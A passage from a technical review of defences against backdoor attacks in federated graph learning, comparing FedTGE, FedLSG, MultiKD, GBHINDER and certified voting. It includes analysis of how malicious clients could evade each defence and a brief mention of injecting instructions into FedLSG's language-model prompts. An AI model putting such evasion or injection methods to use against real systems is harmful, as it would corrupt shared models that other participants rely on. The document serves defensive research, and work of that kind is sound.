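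The random attack was too weak to allow much comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on NCI1, it succeeded 29% of the time with no defence, while the model misclassified 24% of clean graphs. FoolsGold lowered the success rate to 12%, but that could be either because it removed the backdoor or because the model misclassified different graphs. By contrast, FoolsGold slightly raised the success rate in Xu and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset.

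These baseline results should be read with caution because each paper used them to show that its own defence was better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the default settings recommended by each rule's designers, and Zhu and colleagues kept to the original implementations. This is a reasonable way to avoid favouritism, but the designers chose those settings mainly for images. FLAME's noise level, for example, might need to be different for a small graph model. The withdrawn FLAME result shows that a faulty implementation can reverse a conclusion, and researchers have less reason to look for such a mistake when a rival method performs badly.

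### Which rules transfer to graphs

FLAME and FLTrust only partly stop backdoors in federated graph learning. On node-level data, both weaken random-trigger backdoors without much loss of accuracy when clients have similar data. FLAME also helps when the Louvain algorithm splits the graph among clients and when features are unevenly distributed across them. Neither rule helps when labels are unevenly distributed, at least in Wan and colleagues' experiments. FLTrust also requires clean graphs on the server. At graph level, FLAME's results vary by dataset and between papers, and these comparisons provide no evidence on FLTrust.

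FoolsGold isn't a safe choice for a small consortium because it works only if the malicious clients resemble each other more than the honest ones do, and when it fails it can let a lone attacker control the model. The trimmed mean and median offer little protection against these backdoor attacks. Norm clipping should stop a client that scales up its update, on graphs as on images, but it does little against one that doesn't. Krum's behaviour on graph backdoors can so far only be inferred from its assumptions.

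The rules made almost no difference to NI-GDBA, whose clients send honest updates. On NCI1, its success rate was 87% without a defence, 89% with FoolsGold and 85% with FLAME. Attackers can also adapt their updates to the defence, as those in FGLBA did. Most of the attackers in the comparisons above made no special effort to hide their updates, so the rules may do worse in practice.

A rule that catches most malicious updates may still not be enough. *FedLSG* argues that poisoned information that survives aggregation reaches honest clients through the global model and accumulates over the rounds. In the crude model of averaging, the backdoor's strength levelled off near 0.81 with 30% malicious clients and no defence. It levels off at 0.68 if a filter removes half of the malicious updates and no honest ones, and at 0.30 if the filter removes nine out of ten malicious updates.

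## Judging clients by graph information: FedTGE and FedLSG

The aggregation rules tested so far compare model updates, but on unevenly divided graphs an honest update can look as unusual as a malicious one. Two defences for the node-level setting also give the server graph information to compare. In FedTGE, each client sends a number for each node that measures how well the node fits what the client's model has learned. In FedLSG, software turns graph statistics into short sentences, and a language model scores them for signs of an attack.

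### What an energy score is

A classifier's last layer produces one raw output per class, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. The energy of an input $x$ is a single number calculated from the same logits $f(x)[y]$:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y \exp\big(f(x)[y]\big)$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large. With three classes, a node with logits 5, 0 and 0 has an energy of −5.01, and a node with logits 1, 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.86. Energy-based models treat an input's probability as proportional to $\exp(-E)$, so by this measure the first node is about 23 times as likely as the second.

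A model can be equally confident about two nodes but assign them different energies. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same class probabilities as 5, 0 and 0, but the energy is −10.01 instead of −5.01. Ordinary training depends only on the probabilities, so the energy level can drift. Wan and colleagues therefore add a training step to make energy reflect how normal a node looks.

### How a client trains its model for energy

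After its usual local training, a FedTGE client makes altered copies of its own nodes as stand-ins for triggers it has never seen. It adds or removes edges at a node and perturbs the features of the node and its neighbours. It then trains for some further epochs (ten by default), changing only the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals inside the network. The aim is low energy for the real node $v$ and high energy for the altered copy $\tilde v$. The client measures the difference as a relative gap:

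$$s=\frac{E(v)-E(\tilde v)}{E(v)}$$

Directly maximising the likelihood of the real nodes would require a sum over all possible inputs. Wan and colleagues avoid this sum with score matching, which uses only how the likelihood changes from point to point. Because a graph's edges can't change by tiny amounts, they replace the derivative with the difference between a node and its altered copy.

The printed loss seems to work against this aim. It adds half the squared gap to another squared term, so it is smallest when $s=0$, meaning the node and its copy have the same energy. For energies of −5.01 and −1.86, $s$ is 0.63, and reducing the loss would close the gap. The released code may differ, since the experiments show that the step helps.

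### What the server does with the energies

Each client uploads its model and a list of energies, one per node. The server groups the lists with FINCH, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and keeps the group with the lower average energy. A malicious client's graph contains triggers, which should have high energy. This step doesn't need an honest majority, because the server chooses a group by its average energy, not its size.

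The server then links any two remaining clients whose lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and smooths each client's energies with those of the clients linked to it. A client's weight in the average is

$$I_k=\frac{\exp(-E_k^*)}{\sum_l \exp(-E_l^*)}\,\beta_k$$

where $E_k^*$ is its smoothed energy and $\beta_k$ its share of all the links. Clients with low energy and many links count most.

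The similarity test is probably easy to pass. It compares the first node on one client's list with the first node on another's, although the two nodes are unrelated. Two unrelated lists that both average −5 with a standard deviation of 1 have a similarity of about 0.96. This would explain why Wan and colleagues found that changing the threshold made little difference.

### FedTGE's results

Wan and colleagues tested FedTGE on the same networks and models as the general rules in the previous section. Their energy plots show ten clients. For the uneven labels and features, they set the skew parameter $\alpha$ to 0.5. The table gives percentages averaged over the five networks.

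| Division of data | Trigger | Malicious clients | Success, plain average | Success, FedTGE | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, FedTGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | random | 10% | 79 | 35 | 87 | 87 |
| even | random | 30% | 87 | 29 | 84 | 84 |
| even | random | 50% | 86 | 27 | 86 | 87 |
| Louvain | random | 10% | 57 | 21 | 81 | 85 |
| Louvain | random | 30% | 65 | 30 | 81 | 85 |
| Louvain | random | 50% | 68 | 25 | 79 | 84 |
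| uneven labels | random | 30% | 52 | 22 | 81 | 83 |
| uneven features | random | 30% | 51 | 16 | 81 | 83 |
| Louvain | GTA | 30% | 66 | 22 | 83 | 85 |

FedTGE reduced the attack's success in every row without reducing accuracy. The result for uneven labels matters most, because FLAME and FLTrust had hardly helped in that setting. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between networks. With evenly divided data and 30% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on the Amazon network but 43% of the time on both PubMed and the physics co-author network. Wan and colleagues measured success on the malicious clients' test nodes, so the figures don't measure how exposed the honest clients were.

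On evenly divided data, FedTGE did worst with the fewest attackers. FINCH joins every item to its nearest neighbour, so a lone malicious client is always grouped with an honest one, and the server has to keep or discard both. The Louvain results don't follow this pattern.

In the ablation study, which used Louvain pieces and 30% malicious clients, most of the protection came from the energy training and clustering. On PubMed, the attack succeeded 96% of the time with neither component, 33% with clustering alone, 81% with smoothing and reweighting alone, and 33% with both. On the Amazon network, the rates were 33%, 11%, 31% and 5%, in the same order. The clustering method also mattered. On PubMed, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with K-means and 75% with DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups.

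### FedTGE in other researchers' tests

FedTGE's altered copies are random, so it should do worse against triggers fitted to the graph. Two later comparisons are consistent with this. On four node-level datasets with 60% malicious clients, *FedLSG* reports that UGBA, whose triggers resemble their target nodes, succeeded 60% of the time on average against FedTGE and 94% without a defence. FedTGE did better against DPGBA, whose triggers match the graph's overall statistics, and cut its success from 92% to 33%.

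Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested FedTGE on whole-graph classification, a task it wasn't designed for. UGBA succeeded 59% of the time on average and 81% of the time on DD, and Opt-GDBA succeeded 37% of the time. On AIDS, FedTGE also reduced accuracy by six to eight points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the energy model, which focuses on nodes and their surroundings and so misses differences in a graph's overall structure. Both comparisons come from papers that propose rival defences, and the baselines in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' table have the problems described in the previous section.

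### How FedLSG puts a graph into words

FedLSG, published in July 2026, looks for suspicious edges before it judges clients. Each client scores all its edges with a fixed rule that adds up five warning signs:

- The two ends have dissimilar features.
- They belong to different communities.
- Few of the nodes around them share a class.
- Their neighbours are spread over many communities.
- They have few neighbours in common.

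The client selects up to 256 of the most suspicious edges, and a template turns their statistics into sentences such as "This connection crosses community boundaries." Each query describes one edge and one sampled neighbour and returns a single suspiciousness score. The client averages the scores from several queries.

The nodes therefore need no text of their own, but the method does need numerical features and class labels. For graphs whose edges mostly connect dissimilar nodes, it replaces the features with counts of small local patterns.

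A full language model runs only on the server. Each client has a small attention network with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices that adjust a model cheaply, and trains it to imitate the server's model. The edge's rule score and language-model score together give a risk $\tilde r_{uv}$, which reduces the attention that the edge receives during message passing:

$$\tilde r_{uv}=a_1 r^{\text{rule}}_{uv}+a_2 r^{\text{llm}}_{uv},\qquad \tilde s_{uv}=s_{uv}\,(1-\kappa_e\,\tilde r_{uv})$$

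Here $s_{uv}$ is the ordinary attention weight and $\kappa_e$ sets the strength of the correction. The edge stays in the graph, so misjudging an honest edge does limited damage.

For aggregation, the language model receives a prompt with one line per client. Each line gives figures such as the client's average number of neighbours, its density, the share of its edges that join nodes of the same class, the variety of its labels and its model's distance from the global model. Because all the clients appear in one prompt, the model can judge each against the others. It returns a trust score, and the server combines this with a rule-based score into $\tilde\tau_i$ and weights the client by

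$$w_i=1-\kappa_a\,(1-\tilde\tau_i)\,\omega_t$$

where $\omega_t$ presumably phases the correction in over the first two rounds, which the settings call a warm-up.

### FedLSG's results

The main experiments train 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, for 200 rounds on subgraphs made by Louvain partitioning. The malicious clients poison the training in every round. The table lists attack success, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

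| Attack | Dataset | No defence | FedTGE | FedLSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | Citeseer | 92 / 75 | 35 / 75 | 6 / 75 |
| DPGBA | Pubmed | 93 / 86 | 21 / 85 | 8 / 86 |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 87 / 47 | 28 / 45 | 5 / 46 |
| DPGBA | Ogb-arxiv | 95 / 66 | 46 / 65 | 30 / 66 |
| UGBA | Citeseer | 100 / 75 | 20 / 74 | 3 / 75 |
| UGBA | Pubmed | 94 / 85 | 77 / 85 | 32 / 85 |
| UGBA | Flickr | 83 / 45 | 70 / 45 | 0 / 46 |
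| UGBA | Ogb-arxiv | 100 / 66 | 72 / 63 | 0 / 66 |

FedLSG had the lowest attack success rate in every row and kept its accuracy. Random triggers succeeded about half the time on Citeseer and Pubmed without a defence and almost never with FedLSG.

Some of the 0.00% attack success rates on Flickr are weak evidence that a defence works. Three other defences also held UGBA to 0.00%, and random triggers scored 0.00% there with no defence. The models misclassify more than half of Flickr's clean nodes, so a few triggered nodes should get the target label by chance. None did, which suggests that those models rarely predict the target class.

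The FedLSG paper gives the defence's result against UGBA on Pubmed as 32.30% in one place and 42.30% in another. It also names Gemma-4-12B as the language model, although the DPGBA figures for Pubmed and Ogb-arxiv match those listed for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing the data evenly had mixed effects on the defence. UGBA's success rate on Pubmed dropped to 8.79%, but DPGBA's on Ogb-arxiv rose from 30% to 38%.

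### How much the language model contributes

The published settings make the corrections very small. The "aggregation-level trust influence", which appears to be $\kappa_a$, is 0.08. According to the paper, weights lie between $1-\kappa_a$ and 1, so a completely distrusted client would still have 92% of a trusted client's weight. Twelve malicious clients out of 20 would then make up 58% of the average instead of 60%. The corresponding setting for edges is 0.03. Corrections of this size can hardly explain a fall in attack success from 92% to 6%.

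Part of the fall may come from the network architecture. FedLSG uses a graph attention network, while the undefended baseline is a GCN, and the main results include no undefended attention network.

The language model also receives little that the rule doesn't already have. Its input sentences restate the same statistics, sometimes including the anomaly score itself. Against DPGBA on Pubmed, a model with half a billion parameters held the attack to 8.24%, and one with 14 billion held it to 7.25%. The paper infers that semantic guidance matters more than model size, but the result would look much the same if the model were mostly repeating the rule's output. Settling this would require an experiment that keeps the rule and removes only the language model, whereas the client-side ablation removes the whole trust estimate.

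Another ablation tests the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are meant to adapt to how far the rule and the language model agree. By the printed formula, both stay close to 1, and for any edge the larger is at most about 12% above the smaller. The version with fixed weights set both to 0.5 and did worse, but this also roughly halved the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that adaptation helps.

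Each client adds a shallow network and an adapter of rank 8, which is small to transmit, and the server runs the language model. If the limit of 256 edges applies to each client and each edge needs only one query per round, 20 clients would generate about a million queries over 200 rounds. The paper gives formulas for how the overhead grows but reports no running times.

### What a malicious client could misreport

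Both defences rely on information that the server can't check. In FedTGE, each client calculates its own energies from nodes that the server doesn't have. A malicious client could train a second, clean model and send that model's energies with its poisoned model. It could also add the same positive constant to all its model's logits, which lowers every energy without changing any predictions. If two malicious clients reported similar, extremely low energies, they might form their own group, and the published algorithm would keep that group and discard the honest clients.

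Wan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows the defence. Every client in their algorithm runs the energy training, and malicious clients apparently run it as faithfully as honest ones.

The FedLSG paper includes a stronger test of this kind, in which the attacker knows the language model, the network and the weighting, and fits DPGBA and UGBA triggers against the full defense. Attack success rose only slightly. However, under the paper's threat model, this attacker can change only its data and follows the rest of the protocol honestly.

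Another experiment shows how much depends on that honesty. The researchers raised the number of malicious clients from 10 to all 50, and the attack success rate stayed low throughout. When every client is malicious, weighting cannot favour honest ones, so the protection must come from the malicious clients themselves, which suppress their own trigger edges while they train. A real attacker who controls a client's software could skip that step.

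An attacker could also falsify the summary. The server can measure how far a client's model has moved, but it has to rely on the client to report the density, the labels and the share of suspicious edges. In the paper's algorithm, each client calculates and uploads its own aggregation weight, although in the main text the server does the scoring. If clients send finished sentences instead of numbers, a malicious client could include instructions to the language model.

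### What leaves the client

In FedTGE, each client sends the server one energy value per node in every round. These values reveal how many nodes the client's graph has and which ones the model fits well. That might help someone guess which nodes the client trained on. Zhu and colleagues object more generally that checks on the server require access to each client's update, which secure multi-party computation is meant to hide.

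The FedLSG paper states that clients send only model and adapter parameters. But the server's language model needs the client summaries, and the paper counts the edge queries as part of the server's work, so clients probably also send descriptions of individual edges or some encoding of them. Even the summary can be sensitive. It measures label variety as an entropy scaled from 0 to 1, which is 0.29 for a bank where 5% of customers have defaulted. Anyone who knows that defaulters are the minority can calculate the default rate from that number.

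## Cleaning the model instead of filtering clients: MultiKD and GBHINDER

FedTGE and FedLSG try to weaken suspicious clients or edges, and whatever they miss stays in the shared model. Two defences from 2026, MultiKD and GBHINDER, assume that the merged model already contains a backdoor and try to remove it through training. In MultiKD, the server does this after averaging, while in GBHINDER each honest client cleans the copy it downloads, without the server's involvement.

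### Knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Researchers first used it to compress models by training a small student to copy a large teacher's outputs or intermediate-layer activations. To remove a backdoor, a defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a little clean data, uses that copy as the teacher, and trains the original to match it on the same data.

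Removing a backdoor from a graph model by distillation takes a lot of clean data. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked single models trained on PROTEINS with GTA triggers, which succeeded 94% of the time on average. With 5% clean data, distillation left the success rate at 72% on GCN, 79% on GAT and 41% on GIN. With 20%, the rates were 59%, 23% and 21%. Their own method, GraphNAD, compares attention maps, which summarize the activations, and they report that it lowers the rate below 5% with 3% clean data. MultiKD applies the same idea to federated training.

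Zhu and colleagues also doubt that ordinary clean training can remove a backdoor, since the backdoor causes no errors on clean graphs. They ran three attacks for ten rounds, then trained for 200 rounds with honest clients only, which is a kind of fine-tuning on clean data. The clean rounds had limited effect on the backdoors.

### How MultiKD cleans the merged model

In MultiKD, the average of the clients' models is the student, and each model in that average is a teacher. The server doesn't try to exclude malicious models. In the experiments, five of ten clients take part in each round, so the student has five teachers. *BadCleaner*, an earlier defence for federated learning in general, also used attention-based distillation from several teachers.

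The server runs the student and the teachers on a few clean graphs. For each layer $l$, it computes an attention map, which gives every node $v$ one number:

$$A(H^l)_v=\sum_j \big|H^l_{vj}\big|^2$$

Here $H^l_{vj}$ is the activation of node $v$ in channel $j$. If three nodes have the activations (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the map is 5, 1, 1. The server then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A model with activations twice as large would have the same normalized map, so the comparison depends only on how strongly each node is activated relative to the others.

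One part of the training loss, $L_{\text{att}}$, is the squared distance between the student's maps and each teacher's, averaged over the teachers. A second part, $L_{\text{rel}}$, compares how the layers relate to each other. The server calculates the cosine similarity between the attention maps of every pair of layers, which for a three-layer network gives three numbers, and trains the student to match the teachers' values. The third part is the ordinary classification loss on the clean graphs' true labels:

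$$L=L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha L_{\text{att}}+\beta L_{\text{rel}}$$

Both weights are 0.5. After ten epochs of this training, the server sends the student to the clients as the new global model.

The server needs labelled clean graphs for all of this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give it 5% of the test set, or about 41 graphs for NCI1, 20 for AIDS, 12 for DD and 11 for PROTEINS. On NCI1, they varied the share from 1%, or about eight graphs, to 9%. More clean data lowered attack success only slightly and gradually raised accuracy.

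### Why poisoned teachers may do little harm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a poisoned teacher is mostly harmless because it is given only clean graphs. A backdoored model behaves normally without a trigger, so its attention maps still reflect the main task.

Averaging over the teachers also limits what each can do. Write $s$ for the student's map, $t_i$ for teacher $i$'s and $\bar t$ for the mean of the $n$ teachers' maps. Then

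$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert s-t_i\rVert^2=\lVert s-\bar t\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_i\lVert t_i-\bar t\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so this part of the training pulls the student towards the mean map. One poisoned teacher among five has a fifth of the weight in that mean. Normalisation gives every map the same length, so a malicious client can't increase its influence by enlarging its activations.

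This explains why the teachers might not add a backdoor, but not why the student would lose the one it already has. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that poisoned models focus abnormally on certain nodes and that aligning the maps corrects this. But if the abnormal focus appears only when a trigger is present, clean graphs don't reveal it. If it appears on clean graphs too, the poisoned teachers pass some of it on to the student. The cleaning may work partly because repeated extra training changes the weights enough to disrupt the backdoor.

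An ablation, apparently run against Opt-GDBA, shows that comparing both attention maps and layer relations works better than comparing either alone. With attention maps alone, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time on NCI1, 43% on PROTEINS and 35% on DD. With layer relations alone, the rates were 18%, 14% and 15%, and with both they were 2%, 1% and 7%. No run trained on the clean labels alone, so the ablation doesn't measure what repeated fine-tuning achieves without teachers.

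### MultiKD's results

The main experiments use the set-up in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested FoolsGold and FLAME, with a 50% poisoning rate. The table gives attack success, in per cent, without a defence and with MultiKD. The motif attack builds its triggers from small patterns, chosen based on how often they occur in the data.

| Dataset | Random | Motif | UGBA | Opt-GDBA | Accuracy with MultiKD |
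|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 24 → 4.3 | 78 → 2.1 | 74 → 0.1 | 82 → 0.5 | 69 to 72 |
| NCI1 | 32 → 8.6 | 68 → 6.3 | 89 → 3.1 | 80 → 0.1 | 69 to 70 |
| DD | 31 → 7.1 | 65 → 7.8 | 99 → 8.0 | 79 → 6.8 | 75 to 76 |
| AIDS | 25 → 0.5 | 38 → 1.3 | 90 → 3.6 | 45 → 1.1 | 96 to 100 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate of at most 8% and a utility loss of at most 5%, though the random attack on NCI1 slightly exceeds 8%. Compared with the attacked, undefended model, accuracy fell by at most four points, and it mostly rose on NCI1 and DD. A model trained without an attack would be a better reference, but the results don't include one.

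Some of these attack success rates are lower than removing a backdoor alone would explain. After cleaning with MultiKD, the model attacked by UGBA on PROTEINS misclassifies 28% of clean graphs. Ordinary errors alone could therefore produce an attack success rate of about 28%, but the measured rate is 0.1%. Either the cleaned model rarely predicts the target class, or the trigger now makes it less likely to predict that class.

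A test on uneven data raises the same question. Attack success rates stayed below 10%, but accuracy fell to about 60%, a drop of six points under UGBA and five under Opt-GDBA. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't name the dataset or say how uneven the data was. If the dataset was PROTEINS, a model that always predicted the larger class would also be about 60% accurate, and its attack success rate would be zero if the target was the smaller class.

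The paper doesn't give the number of malicious clients, so it is unclear how many of the five teachers were poisoned. This makes it hard to assess the claim that MultiKD tolerates compromised teachers.

### The anchor in GBHINDER

GBHINDER gives each honest client a reference model, called the anchor. At the start of a round, the anchor is the model the client produced the last time it took part. A client that has never taken part first trains a model on its own data alone. Two earlier defences outside graph learning used parts of this approach. In *Fed-NAD*, honest clients train a clean teacher on their own data, and in *SPFL* (2023), they use features from their past cleaned model to supervise the downloaded one.

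During local training, the client compares attention maps from the anchor with maps from the downloaded model. These maps also take the graph's structure into account:

$$H(F^l)_i=\frac{\deg(v_i)}{\max_v \deg(v)}\sum_d \omega_d\,\big|F^l_{id}\big|^2$$

Here $F^l_{id}$ is the activation of node $i$ in channel $d$, $\deg$ is a node's number of neighbours, and $\omega_d$ is the channel's share of all activation in the layer. Nodes with many neighbours and channels with high activation therefore get the most weight. The function $\psi$ scales each map to length 1.

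The client compares each layer of the anchor with the next layer of the current model, $w$:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big\lVert \psi(H(F^l_{\text{anchor}}))-\psi(H(F^{l+1}_{w}))\big\rVert_2$$

Zhu and colleagues reason that a trigger's influence grows as messages pass through the layers, so the anchor's earlier layer should constrain the model's later one. Against Opt-GDBA on NCI1, this pairing left an attack success rate of 7%. The rate was 17% when they paired the same layers and 15% when they skipped a layer. Skipping two layers raised it to 48% and cut accuracy to 58%.

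Another term, $L_{\text{topo}}$, penalises differences between the representations of neighbouring nodes, on the assumption that a trigger adds edges between nodes that don't belong together. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{topo}}$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and both weights are 1 by default. Too large a $\lambda_2$ smooths away real differences between nodes, which is a particular risk in molecules, where a bond often joins different elements. In the same test on NCI1, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the classification loss alone, 29% after adding $L_{\text{align}}$, 41% after adding $L_{\text{topo}}$ instead, and 7% with both.

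### The momentum update

A client's old model may be out of date or reflect only its own narrow data, so GBHINDER updates the anchor $h$ after every local epoch by mixing in the current model:

$$h\leftarrow a\,h+(1-a)\,w,\qquad a=a_0\big(1-e^{-\gamma\delta}\big)$$

To get $\delta$, the client randomly adds and removes edges in some of its graphs and measures how far the current model's embedding of each altered graph lies from the anchor's embedding of the original. A large $\delta$ suggests that the current model is unstable, so the anchor keeps more of its old weights. With the default settings, $a_0=0.9$ and $\gamma=10$, a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives $a=0.09$, which makes the anchor almost a copy of the current model, while a $\delta$ of 0.3 gives $a=0.86$.

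Even at the most cautious setting, where $a$ stays at 0.9 for all ten local epochs, the original weights make up only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the anchor by the end. The client then discards the anchor at the end of the round and saves its own cleaned model as the next one. The momentum update therefore affects training only within a round and does not preserve a clean model across rounds.

The momentum update matters most when client data are uneven. When Zhu and colleagues divided the classes in NCI1 unevenly, with a skew parameter of 0.5, leaving out the update lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% and raised attack success from 9% to 42%. On nearly even data, leaving it out raised attack success only from 6% to 13%.

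### GBHINDER's results

The main experiments use the same set-up as Zhu and colleagues' tests of FoolsGold and FLAME, with a poisoning rate of 50%. Two of the ten clients are malicious, and the server samples five clients per round. The table again gives attack success before and after the defence, with accuracy in the last two columns.

| Dataset | Random | Motif | NI-GDBA | Opt-GDBA | Accuracy with no attack or defence | Accuracy with GBHINDER under attack |
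|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 29 → 6.7 | 55 → 5.3 | 87 → 8.6 | 87 → 6.5 | 80 | 79 to 81 |
| PROTEINS | 30 → 7.5 | 64 → 6.7 | 88 → 9.8 | 93 → 6.1 | 76 | 73 to 77 |
| DD | 30 → 5.2 | 41 → 6.3 | 85 → 8.4 | 79 → 4.3 | 71 | 70 to 71 |
| AIDS | 25 → 8.3 | 38 → 6.1 | 87 → 8.8 | 85 → 2.4 | 100 | 99 to 100 |

Accuracy stayed within three points of the unattacked model. As with MultiKD, most of the attack success rates on the first three datasets are lower than one would expect from ordinary errors.

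The NI-GDBA column is the most surprising, because that attack plants nothing for the client to remove. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the randomly altered graphs make the model more robust, but their algorithm uses those graphs only to set $a$ and never trains the model on them. The penalty on differences between neighbours may help more, since it could make the model less sensitive to a few changed nodes. The results would also depend on whether the attackers fitted their generators to the defended model, as NI-GDBA normally does.

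Outside the main table, the success rate sometimes rose above 10%, reaching 11% on AIDS with the most uneven labels and up to 14% with 20 or 40 clients. In node-level tests, it reached 15% for random triggers on a co-author network. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the alignment loss and includes it when designing UGBA triggers. This attack succeeded 19% of the time on DD and 12% on NCI1, compared with 68% and 69% without the defence. The attacker adapted only the trigger and didn't try to corrupt the anchors gradually.

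### Extra cost and published code

GBHINDER requires more computation from clients than plain averaging, and each client must also store its previous model. Client-side time rose from 0.50 to 3.83 seconds on NCI1 and from 0.13 to 2.73 seconds on PROTEINS. Clients can save time by sampling fewer graphs and edges. Sampling 5% instead of 50% cut the time on NCI1 to 1.87 seconds, but attack success rose from 12% to 22% in a test with GTA triggers and 30% malicious clients.

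Zhu and colleagues criticise server-side defences for overloading the server. In their own measurements, FedTGE added only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds of server time and took less client-side time than GBHINDER at the default settings on all four datasets.

Others can check many of these results with the published code. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, provide the defence, the attacks and the rival defences, with scripts that download the datasets and run on a consumer graphics card. They list three claims to reproduce, which are that backdoors persist after the attackers leave, that GBHINDER beats the other defences, and that it works across different attack strengths and uneven data. They estimate that these take one, five and five hours of computing, respectively. According to secartifacts' *Results*, the evaluators gave the package all three badges,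 for being available, functional and having its results reproduced. The badges apply to the published code, so they don't show that an independent implementation would get the same numbers.

The instructions leave gaps. The third claim includes uneven data, but the two scripts listed for it vary only the poisoning rate and the number of malicious clients. The first claim describes an attack of about ten rounds, but the example settings poison rounds 500 to 600 and continue clean training until round 1,000. If the main table used that schedule, its success rates were measured 400 rounds after the attack stopped. Anyone repeating the work should also note which version of the code they use, since the *GBhinder* deposit (2025) has a newer release.

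### Trust, and a poisoned starting point

MultiKD requires a trusted server that has clean, labelled graphs and can inspect every client's model, so it doesn't work with secure multi-party computation. *DSBP* (Li, Wu and Li, 2025) proposes distillation from several teachers without clean data, but for federated learning in general. GBHINDER works with secure multi-party computation and needs no shared clean data, but it relies on honest clients to run the defence and to have clean data of their own. A client can't guarantee that its data is clean if it buys or collects graphs from others.

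GBHINDER also cleans before averaging, whereas MultiKD cleans after it, so with GBHINDER malicious updates enter the merged model after the cleaning. In the crude model of averaging used earlier, if a fifth of the updates are malicious and honest clients remove nine tenths of the backdoor from each download, the backdoor's strength in the merged model levels off at about 0.22. If the server instead removes nine tenths after averaging, as MultiKD aims to do, the strength levels off near 0.02. With half the updates malicious, the figures are 0.53 and 0.05.

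The GBHINDER experiments fit this pattern. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 50%, the merged model became more vulnerable, but honest clients' own models stayed well protected until averaging. A client would therefore be better off using its own cleaned model than the final merged model.

MultiKD's advantage depends on its teachers. If five of its ten clients were malicious, at least three of the five teachers would be malicious in half of all rounds. The malicious teachers might do little harm if they behaved normally on clean graphs. But attackers who knew the defence could train their models to produce attention maps of their choice on such graphs, and three of them would supply three fifths of the mean map. Only the loss on a handful of labelled graphs would counteract their influence on the student. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

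GBHINDER has a similar weakness in its anchor. If a client's cleaning leaves part of the backdoor in place, the saved model carries it into the next round, and the alignment loss then pulls the newly downloaded model towards a contaminated anchor. The stability check may miss this, because $\delta$ can be small when the anchor and the current model share the same backdoor. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often under settings that let the anchor absorb more of the current model, which suggests that this contamination occurs.

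In the published code's example settings, honest clients train for 500 rounds before the attack begins, so their anchors start out clean. Starting the attack in the first round would be a harder test, and the code has a setting for it.

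## Guaranteeing a prediction by splitting the graph and voting

MultiKD and GBHINDER try to train the backdoor out of the shared model, but neither can guarantee that this works against every attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given graph, no trigger up to a certain size can change the prediction, whatever the trigger's shape and position.

Yang and colleagues designed a voting defence after simpler remedies failed against their own attack, Opt-GDBA. Distillation lowered the attack's score by at most six points on any dataset, and pruning at a rate of 20% reduced clean accuracy by at least 14 points. Their defence leaves the backdoored model unchanged. Whoever runs the model splits each test graph into many subgraphs, gets a prediction for each one and takes the majority. A small trigger reaches only a few of the subgraphs, so it can change only a few votes.

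Zhang and colleagues had already tried a certified defence against graph backdoors, with mixed results. Their defence takes a vote over random samples of a graph's edges. It covers only changes to edges, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the samples are random. Yang and colleagues instead split the graph in a fixed way, so their guarantee holds with certainty. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this kind of split for ordinary graph classification.

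### Splitting a graph with a hash function

A hash function such as MD5 turns a string into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. The defence hashes the index of each node $u$ to assign the node's features to one of $T$ groups. It hashes the indices of an edge's two ends, smaller index first, to assign the edge to a group as well:

$$t_u = h[\text{str}(u)] \bmod T + 1,\qquad t_{uv} = h[\text{str}(u)+\text{str}(v)] \bmod T + 1$$

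The plus sign joins the strings. Subgraph $t$ contains all the nodes of the original graph, the edges in group $t$, and the features of the nodes in group $t$. All other nodes have zeros for features. For example, node 7 might keep its features only in subgraph 5, while the edge between nodes 7 and 12 appears only in subgraph 21.

Changing an edge, or a node's features in any way, therefore affects only one subgraph. This works because the hash doesn't depend on the graph's edges or features. If it did, one new edge could move many others into different subgraphs.

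To protect against changes to both edges and features, Xia and colleagues combined every edge group with every feature group. With 30 groups of each, that makes 900 subgraphs, and a single changed edge affects 30 of them. Yang and colleagues paired each edge group with one feature group, which makes 30 subgraphs, and a changed edge affects one of them.

The pairing leaves the model little information in each subgraph. An average PROTEINS graph has about 38 nodes and 70 edges. With $T=30$, each subgraph has about two edges and the features of about one node, and that node usually isn't an endpoint of either edge.

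### The certified size

Let $T_y$ be the number of votes for the winning label $y$, and $T_z$ the number for the runner-up $z$. Labels have numbers, and in a tie the smaller number wins. A trigger that changes $m$ edges and nodes alters at most $m$ subgraphs. In the worst case, all $m$ of them voted for $y$ and now vote for $z$. The original label still wins if

$$T_y-m \;>\; T_z+m-\mathbb{1}[y<z]$$

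where $\mathbb{1}[y<z]$ is 1 if $y$ has the smaller number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The largest whole number $m$ that satisfies this is the certified size:

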